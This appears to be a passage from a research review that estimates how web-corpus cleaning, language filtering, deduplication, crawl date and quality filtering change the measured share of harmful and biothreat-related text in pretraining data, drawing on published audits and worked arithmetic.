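O'Brien and colleagues don't report shares for each source, but their totals put a limit on the share among academic papers. The calculation below uses their published figures but is not a result from the study. It assumes that the detectors flag web pages in the annealing corpus at the same rate as in the pretraining corpus, which is reasonable because both sets come from the same source.

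The keyword list flagged 9.36% of 88.96 million annealing documents, or 8.33 million. At the pretraining rate of 8.42%, the 20.49 million web pages would account for 1.73 million of these. That leaves 6.60 million flagged documents from all other sources. If every one of them were a paper, the share among the 31.13 million papers would be

$$\frac{8.33 - 1.73}{31.13} \approx 21\%.$$

The same steps for the classifier at 0.5 give 1.80 million flagged documents, 0.19 million of them from the web, which leaves at most 1.60 million papers, or about 5%. If the assumption about web pages holds, the true shares among papers must be lower than these two figures, because some of the flagged documents came from Wikipedia, Flan and the other sources.

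Without that assumption, the limits are a little higher. Even if the detectors had flagged no web pages in the annealing corpus, the share of papers flagged could be at most 27% for the keyword list and 6% for the classifier at 0.5. For the classifier at 0.0105, whose rate on web pages is unknown, the limit is 14%.

How far the true shares fall below these limits depends on how often the detectors flagged documents from the remaining sources. If they flagged Flan, Wikipedia, StackExchange and Camel documents at the same rate as web pages, the keyword list would have flagged about 11% of papers and the classifier about 4% at a threshold of 0.5. The classifier's estimate is close to its limit because so few web pages stay flagged at that threshold, while the keyword list's estimate is almost 50% below its limit.

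The chart of flagged documents by source allows a partial check of the two estimates. Exact shares can't be read from it because it has a logarithmic scale and no printed counts, but O'Brien and colleagues write that the vast majority of the flagged documents are papers and web pages. Together, these would make up only 62% of the keyword list's flags under the 11% estimate, but all of them under the 21% estimate. The true share for the keyword list is therefore probably nearer to 21% than to 11%.

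At the upper limits, a paper is 2.5 times as likely as a web page to be flagged by the keyword list, and 5.5 times as likely to stay flagged by the classifier at a threshold of 0.5. The annealing corpus as a whole differs much less from the pretraining corpus in flag rates, because papers are only 35% of its documents and Flan, which has nearly as many documents, probably contributes few flags.

Counting by tokens would shrink the difference further, since papers make up a smaller share of tokens than of documents. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag about 1.65% of the annealing tokens if it flags 5.2% of papers, 0.94% of web pages and nothing else, and if the flagged documents are of average length for their source. That is 1.8 times the web rate, compared with 2.1 times for the published document shares.

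The estimates for papers apply to peS2o as it appears in this mixture. Most of the entries are probably abstracts, and a full paper would be much more likely to contain two terms from the keyword list. The collection covers every academic subject, so the share among biomedical papers alone must be higher. The researchers built both detectors largely from biomedical papers, so the detectors may recognise proxy content more reliably in an abstract than on a web page, which could explain part of the difference between papers and web pages.

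A direct count could replace most of this arithmetic. O'Brien and colleagues have published both corpora unfiltered, but without the filter's decision on each document. Rerunning the keyword list and the classifier on the papers alone would give that source's share at all three settings, by documents and by tokens. Rerunning them on the pretraining corpus would give the missing share at 0.0105. Expert labels on a few thousand random documents from each corpus would show how many of the flags are correct.

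## Audits that run one harm detector over several web corpora

O'Brien and colleagues measured only cleaned web pages. Broader audits of harmful content provide better evidence of how cleaning changes the share of harmful material, because some include uncleaned pages from Common Crawl. These audits cover pornography, hate speech and similar material instead of virology. But each applies one detector to all its corpora, so a difference in share between two corpora must come from the corpora themselves or from how the detector behaves on them.

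### Harmful pages and pages about harm

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) took a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb and had GPT-4o label them all with one prompt. The prompt covers five kinds of harm. For each, a page is toxic if it promotes or assists the harm, topical if it discusses the subject neutrally, and safe otherwise. For example, a page that romanticises suicide is toxic, while a clinical guideline on eating disorders is topical.

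| Category | Toxic: Common Crawl | Toxic: C4 | Toxic: FineWeb | Topical: Common Crawl | Topical: C4 | Topical: FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
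| Total | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The toxic categories add up to slightly more than their totals because a page can belong to several of them.

C4 has about half of Common Crawl's share of toxic pages but twice its share of topical pages. FineWeb has nearly the same toxic share as Common Crawl and three times its topical share. A detector that didn't separate toxic from topical pages would flag up to 7.5% of Common Crawl, 8.9% of C4 and 14.5% of FineWeb, and its user might conclude that cleaning makes web text more harmful.

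Most of the fall in toxic content comes from sexual pages. Without that category, the toxic shares add up to 2.1% for Common Crawl, 1.9% for C4 and 3.4% for FineWeb (counting a page twice if it belongs to two categories). Mendu and colleagues also found that the sexual pages in Common Crawl were mostly explicit pornography, while about half of those in C4 and FineWeb were subtler, such as racy descriptions of people.

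The paper attributes the lower toxic shares to keyword filters against hateful and sexual terms. That is a good explanation for C4, whose builders are known to have used a list of such terms. For FineWeb, the paper cites the same public list but gives no evidence that the builders applied it, and FineWeb's share of sexual content is almost twice that of C4.

For the topical pages, the researchers used a separate classifier to sort pages by subject. News, health and law were more common in C4 and FineWeb than in Common Crawl, which had more shopping sites. More news and health pages mean more neutral discussion of violence, drugs and mental illness.

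The ratios between corpora are only rough guides to the relative retention of any processing step, because the comparisons don't follow the same pages through each step. C4 and FineWeb come from different sets of snapshots, and the Common Crawl sample is a separate draw. Mendu and colleagues also say their study is limited to English, but they don't explain how they picked English pages out of Common Crawl.

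None of the five categories covers weapons or biology. Terrorism falls under hate and violence, smuggling under illegal activities, and false health claims under ideological harm. A virology paper would most likely count as safe, so these figures cannot show what share of each corpus is biothreat content.

### How reliable the labels are

With a million pages per corpus, sampling error is only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Labelling errors matter much more. Mendu and colleagues tested their prompt on 491 pages that two in-house experts had labelled. It found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it labelled toxic were toxic.

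The researchers chose the test pages to represent every kind of harm, so up to a third of them were toxic. With that many toxic pages, a precision of 87% means that the prompt wrongly labelled about 6% of the non-toxic pages as toxic. This is more than the entire toxic share of any of the three corpora, so the error rate on ordinary web pages must be lower, but the paper doesn't report it.

The prompt's errors are also unlikely to affect every corpus equally. Many of its errors on hate and violence came from news reports that quote hateful statements without endorsing them, and FineWeb has far more topical pages of this sort than Common Crawl. If the prompt labeled 5% of truly topical pages as toxic (an invented rate), this would add about 0.2 percentage points to Common Crawl's toxic share and 0.6 to FineWeb's. That 0.4-point gap would be larger than the measured difference between the corpora,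 which is 0.2 points in the other direction. FineWeb could therefore have clearly less toxic content than Common Crawl even though their measured shares are almost equal.

Self-inflicted harm requires the most caution. It is FineWeb's largest toxic category, at 1.6%, but only 12 test pages were toxic in this way. The published scores imply that the prompt correctly flagged 10 of them and wrongly flagged 7 other pages. A corpus with more health pages might easily produce more of these false flags.

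The prompt also performs very differently with other models. Gemini 2 Flash flagged 55% of the toxic test pages, Gemma 2 27B flagged 23%, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 flagged 3%. Mendu and colleagues had tuned the wording for GPT-4o, so they expected the other models to do worse. An audit that reuses a published prompt with a different model is using a different detector, so the prevalence it measures may not be comparable with the original figures.

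The definition of a harm can affect its measured prevalence as much as the detector's accuracy does. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites a 2021 audit by Luccioni and Viviano that found sexually explicit material on about 2% of Common Crawl pages and hate speech on 2% to 6%. Mendu and colleagues found a similar sexual share, 2.2%, but their toxic share for hate and violence is only 0.2%, or 1.4% with topical pages included. People probably agree more about what counts as pornography than about what counts as hate speech, and I expect "relevant to biological threats" to be closer to hate speech.

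### Measuring a corpus with the word list that cleaned it

An older audit shows how badly a word-based detector can mislead. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran two detectors over ten corpora. The first is a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter. It classifies each sentence separately and flags a document if any sentence is toxic. The second is a word list, which they call a taxonomy because it separates offensive terms for minorities, other offensive terms and harmless names for minorities. It flags any document that contains an offensive term.

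The table shows six of the ten corpora. OSCAR and mC4-en are large web corpora, OpenWebText is an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, and LAION-2B-en consists of image captions. The last column sums the two offensive categories.

| Corpus | Median tokens per document | Flagged by classifier | Flagged by word list | Offensive terms per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 227 | 5.75% | 0.01% | 1 |
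| mC4-en | 397 | 6.09% | 0.15% | 14 |
| OSCAR | 423 | 9.58% | 8.97% | 514 |
| OpenWebText | 634 | 16.47% | 13.8% | 477 |
| peS2o | 4,582 | 9.56% | 17.0% | 136 |
| LAION-2B-en | 10 | 1.09% | 0.89% | 946 |

Measured by the word list, C4 has almost no toxic language. The general offensive terms occur 47 times in its 154 billion tokens, compared with 3.55 million times in OpenWebText, which is a twentieth of the size. Elazar and colleagues attribute this to C4's builders having already removed pages that matched a list of obscene words. C4 still has 158,000 occurrences of offensive terms for minorities, presumably because many of those terms weren't on the builders' list.

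The figures for mC4-en look similar, with a classifier share of 6.09% and a word-list share of 0.15%. Elazar and colleagues describe C4 as their only corpus with an explicit filter for toxic content. But I suspect that a word list removed pages from mC4-en as well, because it is hard to see how a web corpus could have so few offensive terms without such a filter.

An invented example shows what this does to a measurement. Suppose that 5% of the pages in a crawl are harmful, and that 60% of the harmful pages and 2% of the others contain a word from some list. A detector that uses the list would flag

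$$0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 4.9\%$$

of the crawl. If the builders now delete every page with a listed word, the same detector will flag nothing. The true share will be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.40}{0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.98} \approx 2.1\%,$$

because 40% of the harmful pages never contained a listed word. The detector's zero would be the same if those pages made up 0.1% of the cleaned corpus or 10%.

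The detector's list and the cleaning list usually overlap only in part. The detector then measures only the terms that the cleaning list lacked, so the share of documents it flags can be anywhere between zero and the share it would have flagged without cleaning. A researcher can check for this by running another detector that doesn't rely on the same vocabulary. For C4, the sentence classifier flagged 5.75% of documents and GPT-4o labelled 2.1% as toxic. The classifier surely makes many mistakes, but both figures are far above 0.01%.

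### Why academic papers set off word lists

The word list flagged more of peS2o, a collection of academic papers, than of any other corpus. Elazar and colleagues say this is perhaps surprising for a corpus that doesn't come from the web, but they don't give a cause.

Document length probably explains much of why the word list flags a larger share of documents in peS2o than in OpenWebText, since one offensive term is enough to flag a document. OpenWebText has 3.5 times as many offensive terms per token, but the average peS2o document is 5.5 times as long, so it contains more of them (about 0.73, compared with 0.46). The peS2o version in this audit has a median document length of 4,582 tokens, about 20 times that of C4, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used a version with much shorter entries. LAION-2B-en has the highest rate per token of all ten corpora, but its typical caption is only ten tokens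 long, so only C4 and mC4-en have a lower share of flagged documents.

The sentence classifier has the same weakness. If it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag a harmless document of $n$ sentences with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 sentences as toxic, then at 25 tokens per sentence the chance of at least one false flag is about 0.5% for a C4 page of median length and 9% for a peS2o paper. I made up the error rate, but the calculation shows that a classifier could report about the 9.56% found for peS2o even if the papers contained no toxic sentences.

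Vocabulary is the other likely cause. Medical and social-science papers use many words that appear on lists of offensive terms, and some papers are about offensive language. Biology papers, for example, usually use "sex" to record whether participants are male or female. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from web text in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*. They built a searchable index of 8.6 trillion tokens of training data for Apertus, a Swiss open language model. The English part consists mostly of pages that a classifier had selected for educational value. In that part, "sex", "sexual" and "sexually" account for 252 million of the 662 million hits on a list of obscene words.

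Word lists can also produce false matches when a word is spelled the same in two languages. Three words produced 94% of the hits on the French obscenity list. One of them is also the Spanish and Italian word for "with", and another is the German word for "please". The researchers appear to have indexed the larger European languages together, so a good part of the French total may come from harmless words in other languages.

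### A search for chemical weapons terms

The same study appears to be the only audit of this kind with a weapons category. It has 17 terms related to chemical weapons and none related to biological ones. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues found 2.96 million matching documents in English and about 1.5 million in seven other languages.

The researchers reported counts instead of shares, arguing that what a model memorises depends on how often it sees something, not on how much of the corpus it makes up. Their indexing speed and running time imply that the English educational text has about 5.3 billion documents, so the matches would be roughly 0.06% of them. That percentage could be an overestimate, because it isn't clear whether they counted each document once or once for every term it contains.

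Even the 0.06% figure is a poor measure of weapons-related content, because most of the hits came from common compounds with ordinary uses. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues think most mentions of these compounds have no connection with making weapons. Rare terms specific to chemical weapons had substantial counts outside English. A list of biology terms would probably have the same problem if it mixed common disease names with specialist terms, because the common names would account for most of the hits.

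In the earlier report on indexing FineWeb, Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb-2 for abusive language, but published only search times and the average number of hits per query. The averages for the three larger languages are all between 4,000 and 10,000. The search software stops counting at 10,000 by default, so many of the counts may have been cut off there.

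### From general harm to biology

Changing the detector can reverse which of two corpora has the higher measured share of harmful content, and this should hold for biothreat content too. OpenWebText has a higher share of flagged content than peS2o when measured with the classifier, but a lower share when measured with the word list. Of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, Common Crawl has the highest share of toxic pages and the lowest share of topical pages. O'Brien and colleagues' two biology detectors ranked their corpora in the same order but gave different estimates of the difference between them.

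The fall in toxic content from Common Crawl to C4 doesn't imply a similar fall in biology content. Corpus builders set out to remove pornography and abuse, and have had word lists for doing so for years, but the standard web-cleaning steps don't target virology. A sober discussion of viral transmission contains nothing that an obscenity list would match, and nothing in particular that would make a heuristic filter remove it.

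Topical pages are a better analogy, because most proxy content also discusses a dangerous subject without intent to cause harm. If the biothreat share had changed in proportion to the total topical share, 0.10% in Common Crawl would correspond to about 0.20% in C4 and 0.31% in FineWeb. I wouldn't rely on these numbers, because the topical categories largely cover subjects like crime, politics and mental health, and cleaning may remove those pages more or less often than pages about microbiology. But they make it plausible that ordinary web cleaning raises the share of biothreat content.

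C4's obscenity list may still remove some biology pages by accident. C4's topical share is roughly double Common Crawl's in four of the five categories, but the share for sexual content is 0.5% in both. The most likely reason is that the list removed sexual-health pages along with pornography. It could also remove pages about HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, which could lower measured prevalence in C4 more for a detector with a broad definition of dangerous biology than for one that covers only a few pathogens.

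As more developers filter for biology, auditors will also have to check that their own word lists don't overlap with the developers' lists.

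## Language filtering, deduplication and crawl date

Comparisons between finished corpora can't show which processing step changed the share of biothreat content, because C4 and FineWeb differ from the raw crawl in many ways. Early choices about which languages to keep, which duplicates to remove, and which crawl snapshots to start from could each affect that share. Researchers have measured how language filters and deduplication affect academic and scientific text in general, but the effects of these steps on biothreat content, and the effect of crawl date, are inferences from those measurements and from arithmetic.

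### What an English-only step removes

Common Crawl uses a program called Compact Language Detector 2 to identify the main language of each HTML page in its snapshots, and publishes the resulting statistics. In the January 2025 snapshot, English was the main language of 43% of pages, and Russian came second with 6%. The English share may be a little lower by size than by number of pages, since the English filter that Soldaini and colleagues used for Dolma kept only 38% of the data. They used a different program and other snapshots, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

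An English-only filter removes more than half of the denominator and every biothreat page in another language from the numerator. The true share rises if biothreat content is more common in English than in other languages, and falls if it is less common. The measured share can change quite differently, because a detector built for English will classify most biothreat pages in other languages as clean.

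Suppose a raw crawl has a million pages, 430,000 of them in English, and 0.5% of the English pages have biothreat content. The table gives the shares of pages with such content for two hypothetical rates in the other languages.

| | Raw crawl | After the English-only step |
|---|---|---|
| True share, if the rate in other languages is also 0.5% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| True share, if the rate in other languages is 0.2% | 0.33% | 0.50% |
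| Share that an English-only detector reports, in both cases | 0.22% | 0.50% |

The detector finds the same 2,150 English pages before and after the step, so the share it reports rises by a factor of 1/0.43, or 2.3, whatever the other languages contain. That rise is entirely an artefact in the first case, while in the second the true share also rises, but only by a factor of 1.5.

In practice, a keyword list will catch some foreign pages, because many disease and species names have the same spelling in Spanish or German as in English. Foreign text can also produce false flags, as O'Brien and colleagues suspected when their English-trained classifier flagged translation exercises. Both effects would raise the detector's figure for the raw crawl above 0.22%.

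Scientists publish mostly in English, which suggests that the rate is higher in English, at least for papers. The nearest measurement comes from *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026), which processed 26 crawls of German university websites from 2012 to 2025 and used a language model to label every document by type. Academic or scientific documents made up 92% of English tokens and 87% of German tokens in PDFs, but 55% of English tokens and 83% of German tokens on web pages. The researchers didn't check these labels against human judgements, and English pages on German university sites aren't typical of English pages elsewhere.

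### Score thresholds and technical pages

Developers differ widely in the language-identification score that a page must reach, from 0.5 for English in Dolma to 0.82 for German in FineWeb2.

Idahl and colleagues kept every document whose most likely language was German, even if its score was low, and then calculated the effect stricter rules would have had. In the table below, "academic" covers everything labelled as academic research or as scientific and technical content. The relative retention in the last column is calculated from their token counts.

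| Minimum score | PDF tokens kept (billions) | Academic share of PDF tokens | Web-page tokens kept (billions) | Academic share of web-page tokens | Relative retention of academic web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | 86.8% | 64.5 | 83.5% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 35.3 | 86.3% | 35.8 | 72.8% | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 31.9 | 86.0% | 28.2 | 67.4% | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 26.4 | 85.3% | 23.0 | 65.9% | 0.38 |

The threshold barely affects the academic share of PDFs, but on web pages it removes a much larger share of academic text than of other text. At 0.9, 28% of the academic tokens remain, compared with 74% of the others. If biothreat pages were removed at the same rate as these academic pages, a threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 would cut their share of tokens roughly in half.

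There are good reasons not to apply that figure to an English corpus. The strict thresholds mostly removed a small number of very long web pages, so the effect on a share of documents should be milder than on a share of tokens. Even the 0.9 threshold kept 7.7 billion of the 9.2 billion tokens in documents that the model rated moderate or high for educational value. The removed text was probably more like long catalogues, bibliographies or data listings than articles. German research pages also often quote English titles and abstracts, which should lower their German scores, while English research pages contain much less foreign text.

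Language filters may wrongly remove biology pages full of formulas, genetic sequences or Latin names, but there is little evidence on this. The classifier that Idahl and colleagues used labelled 0.3% of all their web pages as Latin. An English-only filter would discard all of these pages, which held 4.3% of the tokens and so were about 14 times as long as the average page. They note that odd labels can come from multilingual, formula-heavy or badly extracted text. Long lists of species or anatomical terms might have the same effect, though this is a guess.

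The same pipeline assigns no language to a document if letters make up less than a fifth of its text. That rule would catch pages of numbers and some pages of formulas. A DNA sequence consists of letters, so it would pass and get whatever language label its letter patterns suggested. Benchmarks for language identification may not resolve this question either. *CommonLID* (2026), which tests classifiers on web text, has 7,553 lines of German but only 50 of Latin, too few to measure errors on Latin precisely. Latin names inside English sentences are a separate problem.

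Reflection AI has largely avoided this problem by changing the order of the steps when filtering training data for Beam, a large language model with publicly available weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes three classifiers that first pick out pages on mathematics, code and STEM (other science and technology). Only the remaining pages go through language identification, so a page full of formulas doesn't have to pass as English, provided one of the classifiers recognises it. This can complicate measurement because the STEM text may include other languages, in which an English-only detector would miss biothreat content.

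### Exact copies and near copies

Exact deduplication computes a short fingerprint of each whole document and keeps one document per fingerprint. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so the results depend heavily on what content is fingerprinted. Common Crawl compares the fingerprints of page content between pairs of monthly crawls and finds very little overlap, about as much as the method's 1% error. Exact matching removes far more when developers first extract the readable text and then pool all their data. This reduced Reflection AI's 245 billion pages to 97 billion documents, and Idahl and colleagues' 786 million web captures to 111 million texts.

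The difference arises partly because two monthly crawls have fewer chances to overlap than a whole archive, and probably also because a new advertisement or date stamp changes a page's code but not its article. Two corpora can therefore both be described as exactly deduplicated and still contain very different numbers of copies.

Penedo and colleagues deduplicated FineWeb with MinHash, which catches near copies as well as exact ones. If document A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C don't match each other, and they keep one document from each cluster at random. A health agency's weekly outbreak bulletins, each reusing much of the previous week's text, could therefore be reduced to a single document, even though the first and last have little in common.

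MinHash also matches documents that aren't close copies. Idahl and colleagues used FineWeb's settings to search other corpora for their German documents, then checked samples of the inexact matches. In these samples, 67% of the web page pairs and 59% of the PDF pairs were at least 80% similar. Reflection AI therefore adds a second check. After MinHash flags a pair, the software usually counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one document into the other, and treats them as copies only if the difference is small. It then keeps the document that is from the preferred source or of higher quality, instead of picking one at random.

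The text around a scientific abstract can affect whether deduplication merges copies of it. The same abstract may appear on a journal's site, in an index of biomedical literature and in a university repository, each time with different menus and links around it. If the abstract contains 250 five-word sequences and each page adds 250 of its own, two such pages share a third of their combined sequences, and deduplication at FineWeb's settings has only a 0.2% chance of matching them. If better text extraction reduces the additions to 50 sequences per page, the chance rises to 63%. A corpus built from badly extracted text could therefore keep many copies of an abstract that a cleaner pipeline would merge, and a biology detector would count each one.

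### One snapshot or all of them

Penedo and colleagues decided to deduplicate each snapshot separately after training models with 1.71 billion parameters on different versions of the text. Models trained on text deduplicated across all 96 snapshots scored only slightly better than those trained on text with no deduplication, and well below those trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus. Models trained on text deduplicated within each snapshot matched the RefinedWeb scores. The researchers also tried several lighter ways of removing copies across snapshots, but none did better.

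The 2013 snapshot helps to explain this. Deduplication across all snapshots kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. When the researchers deduplicated the removed text on its own, 171 billion tokens were left. The procedure had therefore removed over five times as much distinct text from this snapshot as it had kept, and the text it kept was worse.

The researchers hypothesize that deduplication helps mainly by removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies of the same page. Removing clusters of fewer than about a hundred copies may do harm, because a page can reach that number simply by staying online from one snapshot to the next.

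Higher-quality pages seem more likely to stay online in other data too. When Idahl and colleagues tried to download a sample of their documents again in August 2026, they could still get 45% of the web pages in the top tenth of their quality ranking and 35% of the rest. The top tenth also contained more recent pages, which explains some of the gap.

How much the measured biothreat share differs between deduplicating each snapshot separately and deduplicating across all snapshots depends on how long biothreat pages stay online. With separate deduplication, a page counts once for every snapshot in which it appears, or about five times on average in FineWeb. If biothreat pages appeared in ten snapshots on average, their share would be twice as high as with deduplication across all snapshots. If they averaged two, as they might if most were news stories, it would be 60% lower.

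The German university crawls suggest that papers are among the long-lasting documents. Among distinct texts, 58% of PDFs appeared in at least two of the 26 crawls, compared with 32% of web pages. A PDF was also about 16 times as likely as a web page to appear in all 26. Within a single crawl, however, repeated captures were more common among web pages than among PDFs.

Deduplication across snapshots should therefore reduce the share of papers in PDF form, while deduplication within each snapshot should, if anything, raise it. The size of the difference is uncertain because Idahl and colleagues counted only exact matches. A web article may have counted as a new text whenever its page gained a new menu item, whereas a PDF rarely changes once posted.

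### Copying by subject

Reflection AI reports how much text it removed in each subject area, so its figures are the most useful evidence on whether technical pages have more copies than other pages. The volumes are in trillions of tokens, before and after it removed near copies.

| Subject | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.862 | 0.552 | 36.0% |
| Code | 2.422 | 1.167 | 51.8% |
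| STEM | 6.913 | 3.992 | 42.3% |
| Other English pages | 100.815 | 46.956 | 53.4% |
| Total | 111.012 | 52.666 | 52.6% |

STEM pages lost a smaller fraction of their tokens than average, so their share of all tokens rose from 6.2% to 7.6%, a factor of 1.22. The total excludes non-English pages, which Reflection AI processed separately.

There is no separate figure for biology. A biothreat detector would probably flag research articles, which fall under STEM, and outbreak news, most of which falls under the other English pages. If the flagged pages in each group were duplicated as often as the rest of that group, removing near copies would multiply their share by between 0.98 and 1.22. That effect is small compared with how much a language filter can change the prevalence an English-only detector measures.

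This range excludes the effect of removing exact copies, which Reflection AI did before sorting the pages by subject. That step left one document for every 2.5 pages on average. If biothreat pages had about three exact copies each instead of 2.5, it would have lowered their share enough to cancel even the largest increase in the range. The STEM figures also combine biology with physics, engineering and other subjects, which could differ from each other as much as mathematics differs from code.

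The likely effect of deduplication on biology text has to be inferred from how that text spreads. News agencies sell the same outbreak story to hundreds of newspapers, and many sites copy encyclopedia articles on diseases in full, so any deduplication should remove much of both. Abstracts circulate just as widely but often escape near-copy matching, for the reason given above. Theses, course notes and reports from local health departments usually sit on a single site, so deduplication within a snapshot should remove little of them.

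If that is right, deduplication changes the kind of biology in a corpus as well as the amount, leaving a smaller share of news and a larger share of specialist text. The share of text flagged would fall for a detector that picks up a lot of pandemic news and rise for a stricter detector of technical content. Running both detectors on the same text before and after deduplication would be an easy way to test this.

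### Crawl date

Web pages from 2020 onwards contain a lot of text about COVID-19, and biology detectors flag some of it, as the false positives in *Deep Ignorance* showed. The choice of crawl snapshots should therefore affect the measured share of biothreat content even if every other step stays the same. C4 comes from a single snapshot of spring 2019, so it can't contain any text about COVID-19. DCLM-Pool runs to the end of 2022, and FineWeb's experiments used snapshots up to late 2023.

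As an invented example of how much crawl date could matter, suppose that a detector flags 0.5% of pages from any year, plus another 1% of pages in snapshots from 2020 onwards because of the pandemic. Measured prevalence would be 0.5% in a corpus from 2019, 1.0% in a corpus with half its pages from the later snapshots, and 1.5% in a corpus drawn entirely from them. The real increase could be much smaller and would depend on the detector. A keyword list with general virology terms should flag a lot of pandemic news, while a classifier that separates news from research should flag less.

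The date of a snapshot is also a poor guide to the age of its text. Of the 2.19 billion pages in Common Crawl's April 2026 snapshot, only 660.5 million, or 30%, came from addresses it had never visited before. In the June 2025 crawl of German universities, 59% of the tokens on web pages and 92% of those in PDFs belonged to texts that had appeared word for word in an earlier crawl. Because a recent snapshot consists largely of older pages, pandemic articles from 2020 will persist in it, so the extra share from these articles should have appeared quickly in 2020 and should now be fading slowly.

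A researcher could measure this by running one detector on FineWeb's snapshots from 2019 and 2021, since Penedo and colleagues put them through the same filters and deduplicated each one separately. Even then, a difference between two crawls may come from changes in how the crawler worked, as Idahl and colleagues warn about their own archive.

The same comparison would mislead in a corpus deduplicated across all snapshots, starting with the newest. The 2019 snapshot would have lost more of its long-lived reference pages on infectious disease than the 2021 snapshot, because more snapshots came after it. A higher share in 2021 would then reflect the order of deduplication as well as the pandemic.

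## Why quality filtering can make biology rarer or more common

Quality filtering raises the share of biology in some web corpora and lowers it in others, depending mainly on which text the designers chose as their example of good writing. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu more than doubles the share of health text, while an older type of filter appears to have removed pages resembling medical abstracts at a higher rate than other pages. Heuristic rules also affect the share, because those meant to remove garbled pages catch formulas and tables too. These measurements cover broad subjects such as health and science, so applying them to biothreat content requires further inference.

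### How a sample of good text becomes a topic preference

A quality classifier learns which words and phrases distinguish a sample of good text from ordinary web pages, and the developer keeps the pages with the highest scores. DCLM's classifier works this way, using single words and pairs of adjacent words. It does not directly measure whether a page is accurate or clear.

A little algebra shows where the topic preference comes from. Let $g(x)$ be how common a page like $x$ is in the good sample, and $c(x)$ how common it is in the crawl. An ideal classifier ranks pages by the ratio of the two. If $x$ belongs to topic $t$, the ratio splits into two factors:

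$$\frac{g(x)}{c(x)} = \frac{g(t)}{c(t)} \times \frac{g(x \mid t)}{c(x \mid t)}.$$

The factor $g(t)/c(t)$ is the topic's share of the good sample divided by its share of the crawl. It is the same for every page on the topic, however well written, so only the other factor can distinguish between pages on the same topic.

Suppose virology makes up 0.1% of the crawl but only 0.02% of the good sample, and the filter keeps pages with a ratio above 3. The topic factor for virology is then 0.2, so a virology page has to score above 15 on the other factor, while a page on a topic with equal shares in both samples has to score only above 3. If virology made up 0.5% of the good sample instead, its topic factor would be 5 and a score above 0.6 would be enough, so even fairly poor virology pages would pass.

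Penedo and colleagues trained FineWeb-Edu's classifier on a language model's grades of web pages instead of a sample of good text, so the classifier's topic preference comes from the grading instructions. They focused those instructions on school-level knowledge to keep the language model from giving higher grades to highly technical pages.

### An older filter and PubMed-like pages

The clearest sign of a quality filter making biology rarer comes from *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021), which studied the kind of filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. OpenAI's classifier favoured pages resembling WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the filter discarded about 98.7% of the data. OpenAI hadn't released the classifier, so Gao trained a similar one to tell an open imitation of WebText from raw Common Crawl.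 Gao's filter used a random threshold, which let some low-scoring pages through, and it discarded between 41% and 93% of documents, depending on the settings.

Gao then trained another classifier to tell PubMed abstracts from the WebText imitation, and ran it on the filtered text. The fraction of PubMed-like pages fell as the filter became stricter. The fraction of book-like pages, measured the same way, held steady until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents and then dropped sharply. The formula predicts the earlier drop in PubMed-like pages if Reddit users seldom link to medical abstracts.

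Some of this decline could be an artifact of Gao's detector. It had only two categories, PubMed and WebText, and spam or garbled text belongs to neither. The detector may have labeled some of these pages PubMed-like because they looked even less like WebText. A stricter filter removes such pages, so the PubMed-like fraction could fall even if the filter kept every real abstract.

Gao also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the filtered text, and their accuracy on questions about PubMed abstracts fell abruptly at the stricter settings. This drop makes it more likely that the filter really was removing biomedical text. But Gao tested only one classifier and warned that others might behave differently. The filters in common use today were trained on quite different text.

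### Heuristic rules and technical pages

Heuristic rules can remove far more technical text than Gao's results suggest. Reflection AI checked how many of the STEM, code and mathematics web pages it had selected for training Beam would have failed the MassiveWeb filters, which were written for the Gopher model. At their usual thresholds, the filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each of the three sets. In total, they would have removed about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the unique text in Beam's pretraining data.

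The Beam report doesn't break this loss down by rule. Li, Zhou and colleagues (*CuraWeb*, 2026) reviewed a similar set of rules while building a two-trillion-token English web corpus, and changed the ones that were removing good technical pages.

| Rule | Usual threshold for removal | Change in CuraWeb | Technical text at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetic ratio | Below 0.80 | Lowered to 0.26 | Formulas and mathematical markup |
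| Symbols per word | Above 0.10 | Raised to 0.38 | Text dense with symbols |
| Minimum length | 50 words | Lowered to 25 | Short factual entries |
| Maximum text length | 10,000 | Dropped | Long technical specifications |
| Bullet points | 90% of lines | Dropped | Structured outlines |
| Median word length | 3 or less | Dropped | Technical text with many short words |

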